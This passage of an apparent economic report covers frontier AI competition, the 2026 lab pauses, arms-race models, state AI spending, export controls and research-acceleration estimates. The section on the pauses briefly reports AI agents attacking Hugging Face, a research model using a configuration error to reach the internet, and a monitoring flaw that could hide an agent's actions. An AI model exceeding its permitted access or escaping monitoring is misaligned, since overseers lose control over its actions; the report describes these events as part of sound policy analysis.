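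Companies also recruit people through larger deals. In 2024, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license the technology of the start-up Character.AI and bring back its co-founder Noam Shazeer. In 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data-labelling company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Both deals included other assets, so their prices don't measure what either man was worth to the company that hired him.

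Researchers with experience of frontier training are scarce, and higher pay creates few new ones in the short run, so competing bids mostly raise salaries, just as they raise the price of scarce chips. Martens (2024), in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, notes that staff were often the largest item in estimates of the cost of developing a frontier model, ahead of chips. Immigration rules worsen the shortage in the United States. Employers there face a $100,000 fee for a new H-1B visa petition, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

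A researcher's move to another company can still speed up progress if they get more compute there or had been working on something less useful. The researcher also brings knowledge from one laboratory to another. That helps the followers catch up, which keeps the race close but makes a discovery less valuable to the company that paid for it.

Most published figures for pay offers come from rivals or unnamed sources, and newspapers report the extreme ones. These figures are good evidence that a few people command extraordinary pay, but they don't reliably indicate what the average researcher costs.

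### When competition slows progress

Price competition shrinks the prize when prices fall faster than costs. Anthropic says that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, costs about 75 percent less to run than Haiku 4.5, though better engineering may account for much of the drop. In the contest model, if five companies expect price wars to halve a $1 trillion prize, they spend $400 billion in total instead of $800 billion.

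Copying has a similar effect. Epoch AI found that open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Suppose a better model earns its maker an extra $1 billion a month until a rival matches it. A lead of about a year, like GPT-4's, would be worth about $12 billion, and a seven-week lead about $1.6 billion. A $5 billion research project would pay for itself only with the longer lead.

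Laboratories with large revenues have another reason to pay for the project, because they might lose existing customers without it. This may be why short leads haven't visibly reduced research spending so far. A newcomer has no customers to lose, so its only reason to pay is the $1.6 billion it could gain.

Rivals also duplicate each other's work. Laboratories keep most of their methods secret, so several may pay to discover the same thing, and each pays for its own large training runs. If five equal laboratories pooled their compute for a single run, the run would be five times as large. At the slope of 6.5 used by Cunningham and colleagues, this would add about 10.5 ECI points, or nine months of progress at the recent pace.

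A contest that attracts more money in total can still produce a weaker best model. In Tullock's model, going from two rivals to five raises total spending by 60 percent but lowers each company's spending by 36 percent. If each company still spends the same share of its budget on its largest training run, the biggest run also shrinks by 36 percent, lowering the best model's score by about 2.9 points, or two to three months of progress.

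These calculations overstate the waste. Five laboratories try different ideas, and useful ones spread as people move between laboratories and as laboratories see what is possible from each other's products. A single laboratory might also pick the wrong approach, or have little reason to spend without rivals. In the model, a company with no rivals spends nothing because it has already won. Still, the calculations show that total spending is a poor measure of how much competition advances the frontier.

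### The pauses of 2026

If competition forces laboratories to go as fast as they can, none is likely to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory does better by racing whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone slowed down. But executives who really fear losing control of AI may be in what economists call an assurance game, in which they would slow down if they were sure their rivals were doing the same. Outside evaluators who can confirm that everyone has slowed down might then be enough to persuade them, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma someone also has to punish the laboratories that cheat.

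The employees' letter of summer 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, fits the assurance game better. More than 1,200 people at frontier companies signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They ask the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories disagree about what those tools should be. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would prefer laboratories to design them voluntarily first, and Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. An employee also risks much less by signing than the employer would by delaying.

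Anthropic changed its own rules because of competition. Its responsible scaling policy sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It is unknown whether Anthropic would have kept the earlier promise if doing so had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

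The new rule resembles the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take as much care over safety as its lead allows. Anthropic did have a lead, and it held back its Mythos model from February to June, as Amodei recalled in October while defending the company's record. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, also gives the delay as four months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Amodei's estimate that the company gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". During those months, selected partners were already using a preview to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic was also short of compute, so it might have struggled to serve everyone who wanted Mythos.

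| What a laboratory held back | For how long | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general release of Mythos | February to June | Use by selected partners |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks in summer | Other research under tighter controls |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Existing products |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in late September | GPT-6.2, out by late November |
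| Anthropic's pretraining of its next large model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller research projects and new releases |

OpenAI's summer pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work. Monitoring alone adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute of the work it covers. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, until 28 August according to its later *Path to Astra*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on the day OpenAI described these measures, Pachocki explained the pause at a briefing and also spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to move ahead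 and prepare for similar systems elsewhere.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common safety standards and international coordination. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. This is some evidence for the race to the top, since one laboratory made a commitment and its closest rival matched it. But admitting evaluators demands less of a laboratory than slowing down. No company had named a model that it would delay as a result, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

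OpenAI then stopped again after a second incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for 11 days, which puts the start at about 20 September. OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

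OpenAI's rivals kept releasing products during its pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, and Google announced a workplace agent the next day. Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, didn't hold back finished products while its main competitor was paused. All these products had been in preparation since well before the pause, however, so their release dates don't show that either company took advantage of it.

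OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences and had fixed the flaws they found. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

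Anthropic and OpenAI, the two laboratories that had paused, both released models that autumn, as did Google. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. By the end of the month OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and Google's new Gemini Neon was getting very good early reviews, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. The shelved release and the mixed reception of GPT-6.2 may both have contributed to the stall in OpenAI's revenue that autumn.

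### Anthropic's delay and what it costs

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next large model from November to January. Thezvi read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did, and the delay went further than that. "The only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law," Amodei wrote, as quoted in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and compliance, and is moving more than 100 other employees. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use that model for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every laboratory.

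The six-week delay is equal to most of the median stay at the top of the ECI. Amodei called it substantial because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay is small in terms of capability, since the frontier rises by about 1.6 ECI points in six weeks. OpenAI's two training pauses would together have set it back about one point even if all its progress had stopped. These differences are smaller than the margin of error on a single model's score, so the index can't be used to tell whether the pauses slowed anyone down.

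Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay either, because only the company knows when it originally meant to start. The prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. False statements in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so this makes it more likely that Anthropic did postpone the run. But it also means the November announcement was less of a new sacrifice than it appeared. Anthropic may also be able to make up some of the time. After reviewing the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

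Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In 2024 Martens had described the AI race as a game of chicken, in which investors marked down any company that showed signs of slowing its investment. The rise is evidence against that for Anthropic in 2026, but not strong evidence, because the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

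Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours. They proposed limiting how much smarter than humans AI may become, with regulators or companies raising the limit as safety methods improve. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki conceded that laboratories calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Altman and Brockman want the whole industry to adopt common rules, because a cautious company would otherwise lose to a careless one, but they didn't explain who would enforce the rules.

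An agreement between the companies themselves could be illegal. Felstead (2026) warned in the legal publication Lawfare in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, and critics called September's informal agreement a cartel. In the contest model, if five equal rivals all cut their spending from $160 billion to $80 billion, each saves $80 billion and has the same chance of winning as before. Companies would therefore profit from such a deal even if it did nothing for safety, so a regulator can't tell from their willingness to sign whether safety is their motive.

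Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with Anthropic's progress on safety by January. By then the company will have waited about as long as a model usually stays in the lead.

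## State spending and rivalry between countries

A law of the kind Amodei wants would slow every AI laboratory in the United States but none in China. American officials therefore have a reason to spend on AI or to avoid regulating its developers, and Chinese officials can reason the same way about the United States. An advance in one country may then raise public spending in another, and the systems built with that money may alarm officials in the first.

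The dates of announcements alone are weak evidence that one country's AI advance caused another's spending, because governments often bring out existing plans when a rival's success makes them popular. In early 2025, a series of announcements looked like a chain of reactions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close to the best American ones, on 20 January. The next day OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. India's government invited proposals for Indian AI models before the end of the month, and on 11 February the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion. But India had approved its AI programme in March 2024, and China set up a national AI fund on 17 January, before R1 or Stargate.

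### Richardson's arms-race equations

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. The economist R. P. Smith connects them with the view of Lord Grey, Britain's Foreign Secretary when the war began, that armaments on one side make armaments on the other unavoidable. For two countries that spend x and y a year, the equations are:

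**dx/dt = ky − ax + g**

**dy/dt = lx − by + h**

The left-hand sides are the rates at which spending changes. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending, while a and b measure how strongly each country's existing spending slows further increases, for example because taxpayers object. The numbers g and h represent reasons to spend that don't depend on the rival's budget. If g and h are positive, spending settles at a stable level when ab is larger than kl and grows without limit when kl is larger than ab.

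Spending settles in the following example of two imaginary countries, where it is measured in billions of dollars a year. The first country has k = 0.2, a = 0.5 and g = 10, and the second has l = 0.4, b = 0.4 and h = 4, so ab is 0.20 and kl is 0.08. Spending stops changing when both right-hand sides equal zero, which gives x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) = 4.8/0.12 = 40 and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl) = 6/0.12 = 50. If neither country reacted to the other, they would spend $20 billion and $10 billion, so rivalry accounts for $60 billion of their combined $90 billion.

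The ratio kl/ab is the gain of the loop between the two countries. In this example the gain is 0.4, so a spending increase that comes from outside the loop grows by a factor of about 1.7. If a new government in the first country would have spent $6 billion more even without a rival, the country ends up spending $10 billion more.

Middlebury's *Assignment 3* (2024), a mathematics exercise, includes a runaway case with k = 4, a = 3, g = 1, l = 3, b = 2 and h = 2, so kl (12) is greater than ab (6). The two countries' spending starts at 0.01 and 0.02. Solving the equations gives 2.6 and 2.8 after one unit of time, and about 234 for both countries after five. By then each country's spending is growing about 2.7-fold per unit of time.

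A runaway race can also be slow. If k in the first example rises from 0.2 to 0.6, kl becomes 0.24 and spending no longer levels off, but in the long run it grows only about 4 percent a year and takes 16 years to double. Officials could easily mistake this for ordinary budget growth.

### Where AI differs from an arms race

Companies build most AI systems, whereas governments buy warships. American spending on data centres depends mainly on executives, who respond to customers, investors and each other. In Richardson's equations, most of this spending belongs in g, the term for motives unrelated to a foreign government's budget. It could therefore grow quickly even if k, the response to a rival's spending, were zero, and a fall in tension with China might hardly slow it.

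In Richardson's model, a country's existing spending always slows further increases, which is why a and b are positive. But data centres earn money, and if one earns more than it costs, it makes the next easier to afford and a becomes negative. Spending then grows even without a rival. The equations best fit the unprofitable parts of AI, such as military systems or a chip factory that needs a subsidy to stay open.

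Another difference is that one country's spending can help its rival. American laboratories can study the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish, and Chinese laboratories can study American research. But both countries want chips and memory from the same few suppliers, so when one buys more, the other may have to pay more or wait. Richardson's equations include neither effect. They also leave out the possibility of reducing y directly, which is the purpose of an export ban.

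Smith's chapter discusses a problem with the word "race", since athletes know where a race starts and finishes. If governments believe AI has a finish line, such as the first system that can improve itself without human help, they have a reason to spend heavily now. If they expect a long competition in which followers keep catching up, they can spread the cost over many years.

### What governments have announced and what they have paid

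The largest American programme for chips, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, provides $52.7 billion, including $39 billion in subsidies for factories. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had signed more than $33 billion of awards, but companies receive the money only as they reach construction milestones. Intel, for instance, had received $2.2 billion of its $7.9 billion award by August 2025. The Trump administration then used the remaining $5.7 billion, and a separate $3.2 billion award for secure military chips, to buy 9.9 percent of the company, so the $8.9 billion investment it announced added no new money to what Washington had already promised Intel.

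Published figures for the other programmes mix very different kinds of promise. The dates in the table are those of the official figures.

| Programme | Headline | What stood behind it |
|---|---|---|
| US CHIPS Act | $52.7 billion (2022) | Over $33 billion in signed awards (January 2025) |
| US Genesis Mission | No budget in the order (November 2025) | Over $320 million from the Energy Department (December 2025) |
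| US defence contracts with four laboratories | Up to $800 million (2025) | About $2 million at signing for OpenAI's $200 million contract |
| China's third chip fund | 344 billion yuan, or $48 billion (2024) | Registered capital, which shareholders pay in over years |
| China's national AI fund | 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion (2025) | Partly money from the third chip fund |
| China's venture capital guidance fund | 1 trillion yuan, or $140 billion (2025) | 100 billion yuan from the central government (December 2025) |
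| EU InvestAI | €200 billion (2025) | €20 billion for AI gigafactories, with private investors expected to provide most of the rest |
| IndiaAI Mission | 104 billion rupees, or $1.2 billion, over five years (2024) | About 20 billion rupees in the first three years' budgets |

The Genesis Mission connects the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data with AI models for research. It mostly reorganises machines and staff that the department already pays for, so its small budget understates its size. The European gigafactories are planned data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest by June 2025, and EU governments changed the law in January 2026 to allow support for the gigafactories.

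India's government budgeted 20 billion rupees for the IndiaAI Mission in the year to March 2026, but cut this to 8 billion during the year and budgeted 10 billion for the next. Goswami advises India to use the mission's compute to run models rather than train them, and to pay for adapting open models, instead of trying to match the frontier. Neither use requires a budget to rival the hyperscalers'. This advice agrees with the models of races between companies, in which a competitor far behind does better to save its money.

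Public money alone totals roughly $150 billion by this report's own, generous estimate. The total includes all of the CHIPS Act, the full ceiling of the defence contracts, both Chinese industry funds despite their overlap, the central government's share of the venture fund, €20 billion for the EU and all of India's mission. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan almost five times as much capital expenditure in 2026 alone. Spread over five years, the public programmes come to about $30 billion a year, or 4 percent of the four companies' planned 2026 spending. Five years is a short period for China's chip fund, which has a planned life of 15 years.

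The sum leaves out provincial and city governments in China, whose support may be larger than the central government's but is much harder to count. It also leaves out the sovereign wealth funds of the Gulf states, whose AI money is already in the private totals. Abu Dhabi's MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority both invested in Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, and the Saudi state company Humain put $3 billion into xAI. These states want to be AI powers, but much of their money pays for American laboratories' compute. Rivalry between countries can therefore strengthen a competitor's industry, at least until the investing states' own data centres are ready.

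### Tax write-offs, power and guaranteed buyers

Tax rules may matter more to the hyperscalers than any government programme aimed at AI. Since January 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it. A company that buys $10 billion of chips and pays the 21 percent federal rate cuts its tax by $2.1 billion that year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $420 million a year. The total is the same, but at an interest rate of 8 percent, having the money early is worth about $290 million, or 3 percent of the chips' price.

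The effect on cash is much larger. Suppose half of the four companies' planned capex for 2026, about $365 billion, qualifies and they have enough taxable profit to use the deductions. They would pay about $61 billion less tax this year than under the five-year rule, a saving twice the yearly average of all the programmes in the table. They owe more tax later, but can keep postponing it as long as their purchases keep growing, so the rule supports a boom. If they cut spending, their new deductions shrink while the postponed tax on earlier equipment comes due, so the rule also makes a downturn harder on their cash.

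A separate credit pays chip makers back 35 percent of what they spend on American factories, up from 25 percent, if construction starts by the end of 2026. Many states also exempt data centres from sales tax. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that its exemption saved companies $928 million in fiscal 2023. India's 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell worldwide from Indian data centres. None of these measures has a fixed budget, so their cost rises with private investment.

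Governments can help AI companies by offering land and power, because money alone can't quickly secure a permit or a grid connection. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. In November the department lent $1 billion towards restarting a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy for 20 years. Several Chinese provinces have cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips, according to the Financial Times. Those chips use more power than Nvidia's for the same work, so the discount also hides part of the cost of replacing Nvidia.

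Governments can also promise to cover lenders' losses if borrowers can't repay. Friar said in November 2025 that she would like a federal "backstop" for the financing of data centres. Goswami recounts that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a bailout and that Altman said OpenAI did not want guarantees. Such a promise would cost the government nothing at first and would immediately lower interest rates on the loans. But taxpayers would bear the losses if AI revenue fell short across the industry, which is when lenders would most need protection.

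Governments can also support producers by guaranteeing them a price or customers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department promised MP Materials, a mining company, at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for the rare-earth material in its magnets. The government pays the difference only when the market price is lower, so at a market price of $60 it would pay $50 a kilogram. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had told state-funded data centres to use domestic AI chips. This gives the chip makers customers without a budgeted subsidy, but the data centres have to use slower hardware.

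### Whether public research money adds to private money

Governments tend to fund research in fields that already look promising, where companies would have invested anyway, so a simple comparison can't show whether public research money leads companies to spend more of their own. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) avoids this problem by studying changes in defence research spending that came from wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government.

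The study first calculates how much defence research money each industry would receive if its share of the national total never changed. When the United States raised military research spending after the attacks of September 2001, this predicted amount rose far more for aerospace than for textiles. The increase had little to do with which industry had better ideas. The study then checks whether private research rose more where predicted defence money rose more, using data on 26 industries in the rich countries of the OECD over 23 years and separate data on French companies from 1980 to 2015.

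In the preferred estimate of Moretti and colleagues, 10 percent more public research money led to about 5.2 percent more private research money in the same industry. In American aerospace in 2002, $3.0 billion of defence research led companies to spend about $1.9 billion more on research themselves, or 64 cents for each public dollar. Without defence research, private research spending across the United States would have been an estimated $85 billion lower.

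The estimate has changed somewhat with the method. The think tank ITIF (2019) reported 4.3 percent from the first draft, while the 2025 version of *The intellectual spoils of war?* keeps the later range of 5 to 6 percent. The effect on productivity is small. American defence research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, and the paper estimates that this raised yearly productivity growth by 0.005 percentage points.

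Public money can draw in private money by paying for laboratories that companies also use, by producing knowledge that other companies build on, or by helping companies that can't borrow. It displaces private money when both compete for something scarce. Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that much of the extra federal money went into higher pay for researchers, because their number could not grow quickly. Research spending therefore rose by more than the amount of research did.

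Wartime evidence is more favourable. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the agency that ran American military science in the Second World War, which signed more than 2,200 research contracts. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), they found that places where the agency had funded more work in a technology produced more patents in that technology for decades afterwards. But federal research funding was small before the war and large after it, so the contracts may have worked partly because more money followed.

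Apollo's economic effect was smaller than its reputation suggests. Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley, in *Moonshot* (2023), used declassified American intelligence on Soviet space technology to identify US areas that had related skills before the space race. Manufacturing grew faster in those areas once NASA began spending, but the return on each dollar was about the same as for other government spending, and Kantor and Whalley found little sign of larger benefits elsewhere. Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), found that civilian research raised American productivity after many years, but saw no similarly clear effect from defence research. This is a reason to be cautious about the result of Moretti and colleagues, although the two studies measure different things.

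The 5.2 percent estimate can't simply carry over to frontier AI. Suppose a government spends $10 billion a year on AI research and companies spend $500 billion. Another $1 billion of public money is a 10 percent increase, so under the estimate companies would spend 5.2 percent more, or $26 billion. The study gives no reason to expect such a large response, because public money was a much larger share of total spending in the industries it covers.

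There is also little reason to expect public money to attract more private investment at the frontier. A laboratory that can raise $65 billion in one round doesn't need a grant to get started. While researchers and chips are scarce, a government that pays for more of them mostly takes them from someone else. Public money is more likely to add something where companies have little reason to pay, such as university research, open scientific data or new sources of power. It may also help countries without a frontier laboratory, where companies find it harder to raise capital.

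Moretti and colleagues found that when a government pays for more research in an industry, private research in that industry also rises in other countries. The likely reason is that knowledge crosses borders. A statistical link between two countries' AI spending could come from this kind of learning even if neither government feared the other.

### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Because Chinese laboratories did not choose these restrictions, they are one of the few outside changes that could show how much compute matters to those laboratories. The restrictions reduce the compute the laboratories can get now, but they also give China's government and companies more reason to pay for domestic chips that could replace American ones later.

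DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. If the export controls halve a laboratory's training compute, Cunningham and colleagues' slope implies a loss of about 4.5 ECI points, or four months of progress at the recent pace. This estimate leaves out the indirect effect of having fewer chips for experiments. Smuggling, old stocks of chips and copying from American models all reduce the loss, so the gap between the best Chinese and American models doesn't measure the effect of the controls.

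Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give a company headquartered in China, or in another restricted country, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

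A company that rented 750 H100s for a year and used them at a quarter of their peak speed would get about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, training a model on the scale of Grok 4 would take more than 80 years. The limit is low enough to prevent frontier training but allows small projects. The rule adds up the capacity of linked sites to keep companies from splitting an order. It also covers customers who train models on a restricted company's behalf (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

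Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and files monthly reports. Data centres that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule's effect on China's compute depends on enforcement, because data centres have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. If a data centre can't or won't identify those owners, the supplier has to treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

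The evidence that controls raise Chinese spending is suggestive. China's third chip fund, from May 2024, is about as large as the first two together. But the first dates from 2014, long before the controls, and the second was already 47 percent larger. Had the third grown by the same percentage, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, not 344 billion. By this rough estimate, only $6 billion of the third fund is beyond what the earlier growth would have produced. The estimate rests on three funds, and earlier American sanctions on Chinese technology companies may have influenced the second.

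Demand has probably helped Chinese chip makers more than state funds have. Cambricon, which designs AI chips, reported revenue of 2.9 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, more than 40 times as much as a year earlier. Customers couldn't get Nvidia's best products, so they had to buy what was available. Those sales pay for better designs, which starts a feedback loop between sales and chip design inside China that American competition might otherwise have prevented. The loop still depends on factories that can make advanced chips in large numbers, and export controls on chip-making machines limit those factories.

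Export controls cost American chip makers revenue. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in early 2025 after Washington stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. American laboratories may benefit, though, because during a shortage the chips that China can't buy go to other customers.

China has restricted exports too, with much the same result. It began requiring licences for several rare earths in April 2025, and three months later the Defense Department made its deal with MP Materials. Each government's controls helped the other justify domestic spending that might not have won support on economic grounds alone. In the short run, American chip controls probably slow Chinese AI by more than the extra funding speeds it up, because new factories must be built before they can supply chips to data centres. The net effect over ten years is uncertain and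 depends on whether Chinese factories catch up.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Rivalry between the United States and China has eased at times. In their trade deal of autumn 2025, China agreed to lift its controls on rare earths and stop retaliating against American chip makers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). A new Board of Trade followed in May 2026, but the Council on Foreign Relations said it seemed to exclude advanced chips, AI and export controls.

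AI became part of the talks in September 2026, when Trump received China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington. The two governments agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". Neither passage limits spending, chips or model capabilities.

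On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. Six days later the Commerce Department published the rule on rented chips and said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Bessent's department was therefore preparing new limits on Chinese compute while it prepared for talks about AI accidents.

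*China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced the rule. But after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that the United States would keep restricting advanced chips (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

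The following week, China extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, three materials it had previously barred from sale to the United States. This was its most concrete act of restraint. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reported that Beijing was waiting to see how Washington would enforce the chip rule. In Richardson's terms, this looks like a small l, since China did not answer the new measure with one of its own. But it may only be a delay. Xi wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and he kept all his options to retaliate.

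The talks could slow public spending by lowering k and l, if each government becomes less afraid of a surprise. They would have much less effect on g, the commercial reasons to build, which account for most of the money. An incident channel might even let both countries go faster, because it makes an accident less likely to turn into a conflict. Common tests before release would affect the pace of progress more, but only if a bad result led someone to delay a model.

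By the end of November the easing was already under strain. The United States had announced new 20 percent tariffs on Chinese goods, and on 30 November several American agencies warned companies about a "significant deterioration" in China's business environment, Martin reported in *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*. China announced plans the same day to restrict exports of humanoid robots. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That is about five weeks before the 90 days for existing data centres run out.

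## Estimating the loops from data

Cunningham and colleagues provide the most direct published estimate of loop strength. Their calibration puts the core research loop below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. They did not calibrate the loops that run through money, partly for simplicity.

### Fifteen percent needed, nine percent estimated

The calculation combines human researchers, AI systems that do research, and compute for experiments into one quantity called research effort. Acceleration is then self-sustaining only if the product of three numbers exceeds one.

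| Number | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by growth of research effort | 1 | Each roughly triples every year |
| Elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency | 6.5 | Slope of ECI scores against training compute |
| Elasticity of research effort to capability | Unknown | Has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or 0.15 |

One more ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

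To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. They assume that AI gave no clear benefit in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (the natural logarithm of 4, divided by 16).

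Even 9 percent is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point. The reported gains also apply only to the work people do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Ben Cottier and colleagues that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. If AI makes that third four times as productive and leaves the rest unchanged, research effort rises only 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point.

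An average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the coding speed-up Anthropic's staff attributed to AI rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. At 15 ECI points a year, capability would rise about nine points in that time, making the gain 13 percent per point, close to the threshold. But Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which came out near the end of that period, was well above the company's earlier trend. Including its extra capability brings the rise to about 16 points and lowers the gain to 7 percent per point.

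The ratio of 1 in the table is also uncertain. Staff at frontier laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year, but headcounts include many people who do no research. Cunningham and colleagues use growth in the world's chip supply as a stand-in for growth in experiments, and they have no figure for what laboratories spend on AI researchers. Dividing the two growth rates is valid only while algorithms improve at a steady rate. If AI has recently added research effort that hasn't yet led to discoveries, the ratio understates the return to research.

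The threshold depends heavily on which estimate of algorithmic progress goes into the ratio.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 0.68 | 23% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

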